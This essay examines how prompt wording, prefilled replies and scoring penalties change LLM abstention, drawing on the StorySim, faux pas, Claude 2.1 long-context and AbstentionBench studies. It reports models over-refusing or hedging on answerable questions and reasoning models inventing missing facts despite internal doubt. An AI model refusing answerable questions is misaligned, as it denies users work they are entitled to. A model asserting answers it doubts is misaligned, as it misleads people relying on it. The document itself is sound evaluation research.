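On first-order questions, GPT-4's most common error was to abstain, and R1's was to reach its context limit, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. In one unfinished reply printed in the paper, R1 goes through the story event by event, reports mistakes in it that don't exist and goes back to check them. The reply breaks off in the middle of event 54.

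Getachew and Saparov varied the mislead distance to test whether models just name the last place Alice went. They found no sign of that, but accuracy changed with the distance, and their error analysis suggests that non-answers caused much of the change. GPT-4's most common wrong answer was the place where the two characters first met (room_3 in the first story above). It made this mistake at about the same rate at every distance, and its accuracy varied mainly because it abstained more at some distances than others. R1 improved at longer distances largely because it ran out of context less often.

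A reader who saw only the accuracy curves could easily mistake these changes for changes in reasoning about beliefs. The curves are a better guide to reasoning for OpenAI's o3-mini. It was the best of six models on first-order questions and the worst on second-order ones, where it gave an actual but incorrect answer, the first meeting place, far more often than GPT-4 or R1 did.

GPT-4 may have abstained because all twelve sets of instructions explain what characters can see, but none explains what a character believes once the other person is out of sight. Bob saw Alice enter room_1, but many events later he might reasonably wonder whether she is still there. The students apparently assumed that he would go on believing what he last saw. A cautious model could interpret the story correctly and still not make that assumption. GPT-4 gave similarly hesitant answers on another belief test.

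### The twelve instruction texts

For the appendix experiment, Getachew and Saparov kept one storyboard fixed and ran each of the twelve prompts 50 times on GPT-4 and 50 times on R1, for a total of 1,200 replies. All twelve prompts tell the model to read a story and answer a question, state that everyone starts in the hallway, and explain who can see whom. The table shows how they differ in the parts most likely to affect refusals.

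| Template | Assures the model that an answer exists | Instruction about the answer | Advice to re-check | Role | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | None beyond answering the question | No | None | Paragraph |
| 2 | Yes | Be sure to provide an answer | No | None | Paragraph |
| 3 | Yes | You must provide an answer | No | None | Paragraph |
| 4 | Yes | Answer succinctly | No | None | Paragraph |
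| 5 | No | Give a direct answer | No | None | Paragraph |
| 6 | Yes | State the conclusion briefly | No | None | Paragraph |
| 7 | Yes | Give a concise, final answer | No | None | List |
| 8 | Yes | Give a single, final answer | No | None | List |
| 9 | Yes | Give one clear final answer | No | None | List |
| 10 | Yes | Give one final answer | Yes | Assistant | List |
| 11 | Yes | Give a single final answer | Yes | Reading assistant | List |
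| 12 | Yes | You must answer every question | No | None | Paragraph |

The main experiments used Template 1, which includes the plain assurance "There is enough information to answer every question." Template 11 has the most emphatic version, which describes the question as "100 percent answerable" and instructs the model to check again if information ever seems to be missing.

Templates 10 and 11 also ask the model not to repeat itself, presumably because R1 tended to restart its reasoning. But the advice to check again could make R1 go back over the story even more. The same text could therefore reduce GPT-4's abstentions and increase R1's unfinished replies. The experiment counts both as refusals, so the totals for the two models don't measure the same behaviour.

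Several templates ask for a short answer. GPT-4 has no separate reasoning stage, so it has to write out any reasoning steps in its reply, and it may skip them when asked to be brief. Format requirements probably lowered accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests for the same reason. A template could therefore reduce refusals and still lower accuracy.

### What the refusal counts show

The paper plots the counts as bars with 95% confidence intervals. It reports that most of the templates did not differ significantly, and that where a difference was large, template 1 was usually better. The main text also says that the final prompt did not differ significantly from other "similarly-performing prompts", which is nearly true by definition.

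The experiment provides very little evidence about whether an assurance reduces refusals, because every template except template 5 contains one. Template 5 also includes an instruction to rely solely on the information in the story, which might make a cautious model more likely to abstain. If template 5 produced more refusals than the others, the missing assurance and the added restriction would explain the result equally well. If it produced about as many, the request for a direct answer might have made up for the missing assurance.

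Other features also overlap. Only templates 10 and 11 assign a role and advise re-checking, and each does both, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the advice. Both are also lists, while the three templates that insist on an answer (2, 3 and 12) are all paragraphs.

Comparing templates 1 and 12 comes closest to isolating the effect of a direct order to answer. Both give the same assurance in the same words, and template 12 adds that the model must answer every question. But template 12 also explains the visibility rule differently and leaves out the statement that characters in different places cannot see each other. A model needs that rule to infer that Bob's belief is out of date.

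Templates 8 and 9 are a useful control because both are lists without a role, and the assurance and answer instructions in one mean almost the same as those in the other. Any gap between them would show roughly how much the count can change from wording alone. A larger gap between other templates would then be more convincing.

With 50 trials per template, large differences can easily fail to reach significance, so the absence of significant differences is weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter. If a model refuses 10 times out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from about 11% to 33%. If the true refusal rates were 20% with one template and 40% with another, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the second template's true rate would have to be about 46%.

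If all twelve templates were used with the same 50 stories, comparing replies story by story could detect smaller differences between templates, because it would remove the variation in how hard the stories are. The appendix does not specify whether the stories were the same. It also omits the mislead distance, which matters because GPT-4's refusal rate depended on it.

### Good elicitation or a lucky winner

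From these and a few other checks, the revised paper concludes that its main settings "elicit the strongest performance from the evaluated LLMs". This claim is much broader than the evidence for it. If it were right, the paper's scores would be close to the best that each model can do, and a low score would point to weak reasoning about beliefs.

The twelve-template experiment counted refusals on only two models, GPT-4 and R1, while the paper reports results for at least 13. Both are also old, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and R1 in January 2025. Chain-of-thought prompting produced no significant improvement on the same two models, but R1 is a reasoning model and had little to gain from it. The authors varied the temperature only for GPT-4, and this either made little difference or lowered accuracy.

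Few-shot prompts give some evidence against the claim. With three solved examples, the smallest Qwen3.5 model gained 6%, so the main setting did not get the best performance from it, while the other Qwen3.5 models scored about the same. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion one on the questions about events when the prompt had no examples. With three examples, the larger model came first on the version of those questions about inanimate objects. Each model was tested on only 100 stories, so chance may account for part of the reversal. Still, changing the template seems to have reversed the order of two models that were not in the twelve-template experiment.

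Refusal counts also do not show which template gives the highest accuracy, because the extra answers may be wrong. Template 1 may well have raised accuracy too, but showing that requires the number of correct answers under each template.

Selection could also explain template 1's lead. Suppose all twelve templates had the same true refusal rate of 20%. Each would average 10 refusals in 50 trials, with a standard deviation of

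√(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8

The lowest of twelve independent results falls about 1.6 standard deviations below the average, and the highest about as far above it. The best template would therefore typically show five or six refusals and the worst about 15. Comparing five with 15 gives a p-value of about 0.025, which looks significant even though the templates are identical. A tester who picked the best template and then compared it with the rest would conclude that its wording had cut refusals by almost half.

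Template 1 did better in most of the comparisons with large differences, but this doesn't rule that out. All eleven comparisons on a given model use the same count for template 1, so if that count happened to be low by chance, template 1 would look better than many of the others at once. Similar results on both GPT-4 and R1 would be better evidence, because the two models' replies are separate samples.

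Selection is a problem if the authors tried all twelve templates and kept the best one, because template 1's refusal rate in the experiment is then probably too low. If they wrote template 1 first and added the other eleven to see whether any did better, its lead is a fair result. The paper says that they experimented with different prompts to reduce refusals and calls template 1 the prompt from the final experiments, which fits either order.

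The authors did choose the stories' setting based on results. They tested GPT-4 on stories set in rooms off a hallway, holes in a field and conference calls. Accuracy was similar for most mislead distances, and where it differed more, it was highest for the hallway. They give this as their reason for using the hallway in the other experiments. Choosing the easiest setting is reasonable if the aim is to show the best a model can do. But they tested the settings only on GPT-4, and another model might have done better with the holes or the calls.

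### Runs that would separate the explanations

The simplest way to check whether template 1 did best by luck is to run it and a few of the other templates again on new stories. If it was luck, its refusal rate should rise to about the same level as theirs. With 400 stories per template and a true refusal rate of 20%, the standard error is two percentage points, so a rate of 11% would be very unlikely to appear again by chance. StorySim can generate the stories automatically, and every template should be tested on the same ones.

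To measure the assurance's effect, a tester could write four versions of template 1 that differ only in whether they include the assurance, an order to answer, both or neither. Detecting a fall in refusals from 20% to 10% with 80% power takes about 200 stories per version, or fewer if the analysis compares replies to the same story. A fifth version could state that characters keep believing what they last saw. If that sentence reduced GPT-4's abstentions more than the assurance did, the abstentions probably came from ambiguity in the question rather than a tendency to avoid answering.

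The tester should also count abstentions and unfinished replies separately, and compare accuracy only on stories that the model answered under both templates. R1 should be run again with a higher length limit, if the service allows one. If its refusals then disappear under every template, the earlier differences between templates came from the length of its reasoning.

None of these runs would show whether template 1 suits GPT-4 and R1 better than the other models. Wording might favour some models over others, as layout did in Sclar and colleagues' tests. Checking this would require giving all twelve templates to every model in the comparison and testing statistically whether any template favours particular models. With 13 models and 200 stories, that would take 31,200 replies. If template 1 reduced refusals by a similar amount for every model, it would be a good choice for the benchmark.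 If it helped GPT-4 much more than the Llama models, the choice of instructions would partly determine GPT-4's lead or deficit in the main results.

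## Rewording a question so that a hesitant model commits

StorySim's twelve templates changed several things at once, so its refusal counts could not isolate the effect of any particular wording. Two experiments from 2023 made much smaller changes. In one, psychologists reworded a question about what a character knew, and in the other, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote the first few words of its model's reply. Each change raised a low score to a nearly perfect one. Many of the original failures were abstentions, so the models may have been able to answer correctly before the changes.

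### The faux pas test

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B a faux pas test and four other theory-of-mind tests. In the faux pas test, a faux pas is a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. The human comparison group had 250 people, 51 of whom took the faux pas test. Follow-up experiments brought the human sample to 1,907.

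The researchers used 15 stories, ten from a published test and five new ones. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Four questions follow: whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, a check on a detail of the story, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The researchers scored only the last question. The correct answer was always no, and any other reply, including "it is unclear", scored zero.

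This was the only test on which GPT-4 did worse than people. The paper reports differences from human scores of −0.40 for GPT-4 and −0.80 for GPT-3.5. These are apparently proportions of the maximum score, which would put GPT-4 about 40 percentage points below people. (The paper labels them Z, but a Z-score of −0.40 could not give the reported P-value of 0.00005.) LLaMA2-70B did better than people, scoring 100% in all but one run.

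GPT-4 recognised that the remarks were hurtful, but when asked whether the speaker knew, it usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. People almost never gave non-committal answers, according to the authors' replies to referees in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*.

One referee nevertheless sided with GPT-4, and thought the draft's example, a story about an apple pie, left it unclear whether the character who insulted the pie knew what kind it was. The revised paper instead uses the curtains story, on which people agreed more often (92% correct, against 78% for the pie). But the curtains story doesn't state what Lisa knew either, so the "correct" answer is the one that most people infer.

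### Three explanations for the abstentions

The researchers considered three explanations. A simple model that is not in the paper makes the differences between them clearer. Let p be the probability the language model assigns to "the speaker did not know", and t the threshold p must reach before the language model gives that answer.

- **Failure of inference:** the model doesn't work out what the speaker knew, so p carries no information about the story.
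- **Buridan's ass:** the model thinks of both possibilities but can't rank them, so p stays near 50%. The name comes from a donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay.
- **Hyperconservatism:** the model ranks the right explanation first, so p is high, but t is even higher.

Only the first two are failures of ability. To distinguish the three, Strachan and colleagues repeated the test with a different final question. The original asked, for example, whether Richard remembered that James had given him a toy aeroplane. The new one asked whether it was "more likely that Richard remembered or did not remember". In the simple model, this change lowers t to about 50% and doesn't change p. A hyperconservative model should now answer correctly, a model that can't rank the possibilities should call them equally likely, and a model that can't make the inference should still fail.

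GPT-4 answered correctly for all 15 stories in all 15 chats. GPT-3.5 also improved a lot, though it needed a follow-up question on about 3% of items and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9%. Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's earlier low score came from excessive caution.

That conclusion goes slightly too far. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that scores barely rose when the original replies were rescored to give credit for mentioning the correct answer as a possibility. So GPT-4 was not regularly offering the right explanation and losing the point for hedging. It may have worked out the explanation without mentioning it, or the new question may have prompted it to work out something it would otherwise have skipped. The paper's discussion leans towards the second possibility, suggesting that GPT models can make such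 inferences but don't make them spontaneously. GPT-4 had the ability in either case, but the problem was purely one of willingness only if it had already worked out the explanation.

### Stories in which the speaker did know

In every story so far, the speaker was unaware. A model that always answered "didn't know" would therefore get full marks regardless of the story, which might explain LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score. After a referee raised this possible bias, the researchers wrote six new stories with three endings each.

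In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion, he meets his old classmate Amanda. In the faux pas version, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes that boy won't come. In the neutral version, she asks Michael where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is. In every version, the final question is whether it is more likely that Amanda knew or didn't know that Michael was her former classmate.

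Each model answered each version 15 times, giving 90 answers per type of ending. A new sample of 900 people answered one version each. GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. People and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral remark from the one that implied knowledge, so its high score on the original test was probably due largely to bias.

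The table shows how often each group said that it was unsure or that it was impossible to tell.

| Who answered | Faux pas | Neutral remark | Remark implying knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 of 303 (4%) | 28 of 303 (9%) | 0 of 298 (0%) |
| GPT-4 | 6 of 90 (7%) | 42 of 90 (47%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

GPT-4 abstained most often when the story contained the least evidence for an answer. This is good evidence that it was using the story and that the new question had not simply forced it to choose. It still abstained more often than people did, even when Amanda's remark made the answer fairly obvious.

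The answers to the first question, whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, are consistent with this. After the neutral remark, GPT-4 answered yes 15% of the time, people 19%, GPT-3.5 71%, and LLaMA2-70B 100%.

GPT-4 was tested on the original questions in April 2023 and on the reworded ones in April and May, but not on the control stories until October and November. OpenAI could have changed the model in between. The control therefore shows that GPT-4 could tell the stories apart in the autumn, which makes it likely but not certain that it could in the spring.

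### An out-of-place sentence in a long document

Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, could take in about 200,000 tokens, or around 500 pages. That month Gregory Kamradt tested how well it could find a single sentence in a text of that length. He took a collection of Paul Graham's essays about startups and inserted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. When he asked Claude for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, it often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer.

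Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* argues that the model could find a sentence planted in a long document but was reluctant to rely on it. In its own version of the test, Anthropic inserted a line declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into a US spending bill. Claude noticed the line but would not treat the holiday as real. Anthropic had trained Claude not to answer from a document that didn't contain enough information to justify the answer, and it suspects that this training caused the reluctance.

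Anthropic then repeated Kamradt's test with one change. It started Claude's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and let the model continue. The score rose from 27% to 98%.

The technique, called prefilling, works because a language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the reply so far. When the tester supplies the first k tokens of the reply, the model continues from token k + 1 as if it had generated the earlier ones. The model itself doesn't change, but some replies that were likely before become very unlikely.

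Suppose that Claude would begin 70% of its replies with "Unfortunately" and the other 30% with a direct answer. After "Unfortunately", it mentions the sandwich 2% of the time, and after a direct opening 90% of the time. Its score is then

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 90% ≈ 28%

If the tester supplies the direct opening every time, the score rises to 90%, although the model is no better at either kind of reply. (These numbers are invented, but they show how a fixed opening could produce a jump of the size that Anthropic saw.)

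Anthropic's opening blocks "Unfortunately", but it also ends in a colon, which makes a quotation the obvious continuation. Claude therefore has to find a sentence and copy it out just before answering. Some of the gain could come from this extra step, much as "Let's think step by step" helped in Kojima and colleagues' tests. Testers could check this by comparing two other prompts, one that starts the reply with a plain "The answer is" and one that asks the model to quote a sentence first but lets it write its own opening.

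To show that searching was not the main problem, Anthropic asked about a sentence that was already in Paul Graham's essays, on what he did a few hours before Yahoo announced its acquisition of his company. With no change to the prompt, Claude answered correctly wherever the passage was. This supports the view that Claude hesitated over the inserted sentence because it was out of place. But Graham's essays are on the public internet, and Claude may have learned the answer in training. A question about an unpublished document would have been a better control.

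The page also contradicts itself about this question. It says the new opening "improves" performance on sentences that belong in the document, to 90–95%, but that would be a small decline if Claude had already answered correctly in every position.

### Whether the new wording changes the task

A higher score after rewording is evidence of a hidden ability only if the new prompt tests the same thing as the old one. The new prompt might instead give a hint, remove a legitimate answer or require less evidence for an answer.

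The new wording might raise the score by hinting at the right answer. The original faux pas question mentions only the possibility that the speaker knew, whereas the new one also mentions the possibility that the speaker didn't, which might be enough to suggest the answer. The stories about Michael and Amanda control for this by keeping the wording and reversing the correct answer. GPT-4's answers changed with the story, so a hint can't explain much of its improvement. The prompt also doesn't assure the model that an answer exists, whereas StorySim's does.

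Claude's opening contains a more obvious hint, because it implies that a relevant sentence exists and that one sentence is enough. A tester could check the hint's effect by inserting a second out-of-place sentence, such as one about the best thing to do in Chicago. If the opening only makes Claude look for something odd, Claude should sometimes copy the wrong sentence.

Rewording can also make it harder for a model to say "I can't tell", which can badly distort results. One referee asked GPT-4 whether someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have, but provided no story and allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers. Over 15 attempts, GPT-4 almost always said yes. Researchers can check for this problem by including cases in which abstaining is correct and counting how often the model still abstains. GPT-4 passed this check with the likelihood question, since it was unsure in 47% of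 the neutral cases. GPT-3.5 never abstained in those cases, so for that model the new question may well have worked partly by forcing a choice.

Anthropic reports no such control for Claude. An easy one would be to remove the inserted sentence from the same essays and see whether Claude makes up an answer. Suppose that half the documents lack the sentence and that Claude always abstains correctly on these without the new opening. Its overall accuracy is then (27% + 100%)/2, or 63.5%. The new opening would lower that accuracy if it led Claude to invent an answer for more than 71% of the documents without the sentence. The true rate may be far lower, but the rise from 27% to 98% doesn't measure it. Anthropic had advertised Claude 2.1 as three to four times less likely than Claude 2.0 to say wrongly that a document supported a claim. The new opening may have undone some of that improvement.

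The objection about evidence is correct for the faux pas test. Changing "Did Lisa know?" to "Is it more likely that she knew or didn't?" turns a question of fact into a request for a best guess, so a careful person could consistently decline the first and answer the second. GPT-4's perfect score on the second question suggests that its answers to the first were more cautious than most people's, not that they were wrong.

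The natural control is to give both wordings to people. Strachan and colleagues gave people the original wording with the original stories and the new wording with the control stories, but they list no human sample for the new wording with the original stories, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4's perfect score on that combination. Another control is to ask each model for a probability and apply the same cut-off to all of them. If GPT-4 put the chance that Lisa didn't know at 95% and still declined the original question, the problem would clearly be its threshold for answering. If it said 55%, declining would be reasonable, and the low probability would need explaining.

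For Claude, the equivalent control would vary how trustworthy the inserted sentence looks. An unexplained line about sandwiches in an essay on startups is weak evidence about San Francisco, and an out-of-place holiday in a spending bill could be a mistake. If the opening makes Claude accept dubious sentences as often as well-supported ones, it has lowered Claude's standard of evidence in general.

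Even a reworded test that passes all these controls shows only that the model can produce the right answer when asked in a certain way. The explanations that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 volunteered with their correct answers to the likelihood question, which are classified in the supplement, were most often circular, such as saying that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new because she made the remark without realising it. Full explanations were rare. A later model, GPT-4o, showed a similar weakness in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026). The beliefs and desires it inferred from people's actions did not fit the actions it predicted from beliefs and desires. GPT-4 could evidently pick the likelier explanation, but that may be a narrower skill than the one psychologists use the test to measure in people.

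### Newer models and current interfaces

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up to the faux pas result is *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026), but its data are from November 2023. In pilot tests, the GPT models tended to list several possibilities, so the researchers told them to choose the single most likely answer, keep it short and adopt the characters' perspective. GPT-4 then scored 92% in both English and German, close to the 95% an earlier study found for adults.

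The instruction may explain much of the difference from Strachan and colleagues' result, but the researchers list several other possible reasons. They used a version of the test with six scored questions per story, tested a later version of GPT-4, and recorded hedging separately instead of marking hedged answers wrong. The instruction got GPT-4 to name an answer, but the model still hedged often, using words such as "maybe" in about 36% of its English answers and 42% of its German ones.

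*UniToMBench* (2025) tested a different change to the prompt, comparing faux pas accuracy with and without an instruction to take a character's perspective. With the instruction, GPT-4o rose from 64.8% to 70.7%, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 73.8% to 65.0%, and GPT-3.5 fell from 32.9% to 9.3%. The change reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A rewording that helps one hesitant model should therefore be tested on each of the others before it becomes their standard prompt.

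Reasoning models may need such rewording less. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models including GPT-5 and found that reasoning models coped better with changes to prompts and stories than earlier models had. Their tests did not include faux pas stories, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 would abstain on "Did Lisa know?".

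Anthropic's experiment can no longer be run in its original form on the company's newest models. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling and explained how to do it. But according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it on any cloud service. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a forum post by the user cormierjohn, reproduces Claude Opus 4.7's error message that the conversation must end with a user message.

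This can mislead testers who reuse old code. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, automatically adds a user message whenever a request ends with the start of a reply. The request then succeeds, but the model writes a new reply instead of continuing the one supplied. A harness built on such software could run an old prefilled template without error and report scores for a different prompt, so testers should check the exact text that reaches the model.

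Testers could once also require a model to reply through a particular tool, such as a form with a field for the final answer. But according to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that force the use of a tool. The notes recommend "structured outputs" instead, which make the reply follow a set format. A format that puts the most relevant sentence in the first field and the answer in the second would reproduce the order of Anthropic's 2023 prompt. The first field should allow "none", so that the model doesn't have to quote a sentence when the documents contain nothing relevant.

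The simplest substitute for prefilling a reply is to ask for the opening in the prompt. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* suggested this to chat users in 2023 and predicted a similar effect, but warned that the method might not work beyond the scenario Anthropic had tested. An instruction is weaker than a prefilled reply because the model may not follow it, so testers should count how often the requested opening appears. Testers can still write the start of the reply for open-weight models they run themselves, because they control the whole text. If only some models in a comparison allow prefilling, using it for those alone would give them an advantage unrelated to ability.

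## What instructions to answer do when some questions have no answer

On StorySim and the original faux pas test, abstaining could only lower a model's score. Outside such tests, people also ask unanswerable questions, and wording that discourages abstention may lead a model to invent an answer.

### A benchmark on which abstaining can be correct

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others assume something false, ask for an opinion, or concern events too recent for the model's training data. The rest either come with text that lacks a needed fact or are unclear, such as a question about when "we" last missed a tournament that doesn't name the team.

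For mathematics and science, the researchers adapted GPQA Diamond, three mathematics subjects from MMLU, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They picked questions that give information before asking anything, and paired each with a copy that omits it. For example, "A tank holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute. How long does it take to empty?" would become "How long does it take to empty?" A model should answer the first version and abstain on the second.

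A small Llama model classifies each reply as an abstention or not. A reply counts as an abstention if it asks for clarification, corrects a false assumption or expresses clear uncertainty, even if it also gives a partial answer. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model being tested abstains. A second measure, precision, is the share of that model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.

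The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt includes the dataset's own label for whether the model should abstain, along with a warning that the label may be wrong. Seeing the label could still bias the judge's verdicts.

### What reasoning training changed

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, each with the ordinary model it was trained from. The table shows averages across the datasets.

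| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, trained from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other, an average of 24 points, which the paper reports as "24%". At these rates, on a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, Qwen would handle about 146 correctly and s1.1 about 123. A standard benchmark contains only answerable questions, so s1.1 would appear to be the better model.

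The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They sometimes gave a definite final answer even though their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent, but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. GPT-4 had the opposite problem on the faux pas test, where it could pick the right answer but didn't commit to it.

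Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general effect of reasoning training. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, published a version after each training stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered average recall by only one or two points.

The prompt may also have contributed to s1.1's 28-point drop. After s1.1 finished reasoning, the harness inserted "Final Answer:" and let the model continue. Like the opening that Anthropic wrote for Claude 2.1, this text makes a direct answer the natural continuation. Running s1.1 without it would show how much of the drop came from the training. All these models are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones may behave differently.

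### What a changed system prompt repaired

Kirichenko and colleagues then wrote a system prompt that encourages abstention. It tells the model to reply "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence is insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question is underspecified or makes a false assumption. Abstention recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. Because the same models abstained more under different instructions, some of their earlier failures to abstain reflected how they interpreted the task.

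The researchers doubt that the prompt fixes the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Their doubt is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle the question. The prompt describes several of the situations the benchmark tests, so a model could match questions to those descriptions without reasoning any better about uncertainty. A fairer test would use kinds of unanswerable questions that the prompt doesn't describe.

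A prompt can also make a model decline more answerable questions without changing its precision. Suppose a model faces 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and abstains on 50 of the unanswerable ones and 5 of the answerable ones. With a new prompt, those numbers rise to 80 and 8. Precision is 91% both times, but the model now wrongly declines 60% more answerable questions. Testers should therefore report the share of answerable questions declined as well as precision.

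Telling a model that every question has an answer encourages the opposite behavior and would presumably lower recall, but only a separate experiment could measure by how much. It might not help with the answerable questions either, since Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that prompts meant to suppress refusals can reduce accuracy.

### When a guess is worth making

Whether a model should guess depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

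p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p). This is greater than 0 only if p > c/(1 + c), so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. The threshold is 0 when c = 0, so any guess is worth making. It rises to 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3. A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 points when c = 0, 0.2 when c = 1 and −0.6 when c = 3, so it should abstain only when c = 3.

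Ordinary accuracy scoring sets c at 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The paper reviews ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which the paper argues favours models that guess. The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how much of the guessing it explains, since benchmark scores mostly affect models indirectly.

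OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two models. The smaller GPT-5 reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The table applies the three penalties to those results.

| Penalty c | Answer only above this confidence | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
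|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |

Under accuracy scoring, o4-mini scores two points higher, but any penalty above about 0.04 for each wrong answer reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 or 3, both models score below 0, which is what a model that always abstained would score. The models might have answered fewer questions if the prompt had mentioned a penalty, so the negative scores don't show how well they can adapt to one.

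### Refusal rates of up to 70%

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its results in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. On two tests of factual knowledge run without web search, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

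On SimpleQA, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Their accuracy when answered, a, was therefore similar, and the gap in their accuracy scores came mainly from r, the share of non-answers. With a penalty for wrong answers, the average score per question becomes

score = (1 − r) × (a − c(1 − a))

If two models have the same accuracy a on the questions they answer, the penalty c for a wrong answer determines which one scores higher. The model that answers more questions scores higher when a is above c/(1 + c) and lower when a is below it.

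Claude may have declined the wrong questions. A model that declines most questions should be able to answer only those it is surest of, which would raise its accuracy on the questions it answers. Claude's accuracy on those was no higher than o3's, so either Claude knew fewer of these facts or it was poor at choosing which questions to decline. Not every refusal came from uncertainty, since Sonnet 4 declined to name a public figure's wedding venue on privacy grounds.

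### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and that a wrong answer carries a penalty of t/(1 − t). (Their 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) For ordinary accuracy scoring, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, they would instead tell the model to give its best guess even if it is unsure. Their scheme therefore includes refusal-avoidance wording where it accurately describes the scoring.

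The proposal works only if models adjust to the stated penalty. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with multiple-choice questions from medical exams, MMLU and GPQA. The table shows average scores on GPQA, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always refusing.

| Points for a correct / wrong answer | Threshold | Score, prompt without the rule | Score, prompt with the rule |
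|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | 89% | −3.66 | −3.47 |
| +1 / −4 | 80% | −1.59 | −1.52 |
| +4 / −1 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| +8 / −1 | 11% | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Stating the rule in the prompt barely helped. GPT-4o got about 52% of the GPQA questions right, so answering every question with a penalty of 8 per wrong answer gave it about 0.52 − 0.48 × 8, or −3.3. With the rule stated, it scored −3.2. In the two settings with low thresholds, the models declined some questions, although even a random guess among four options is worth making there.

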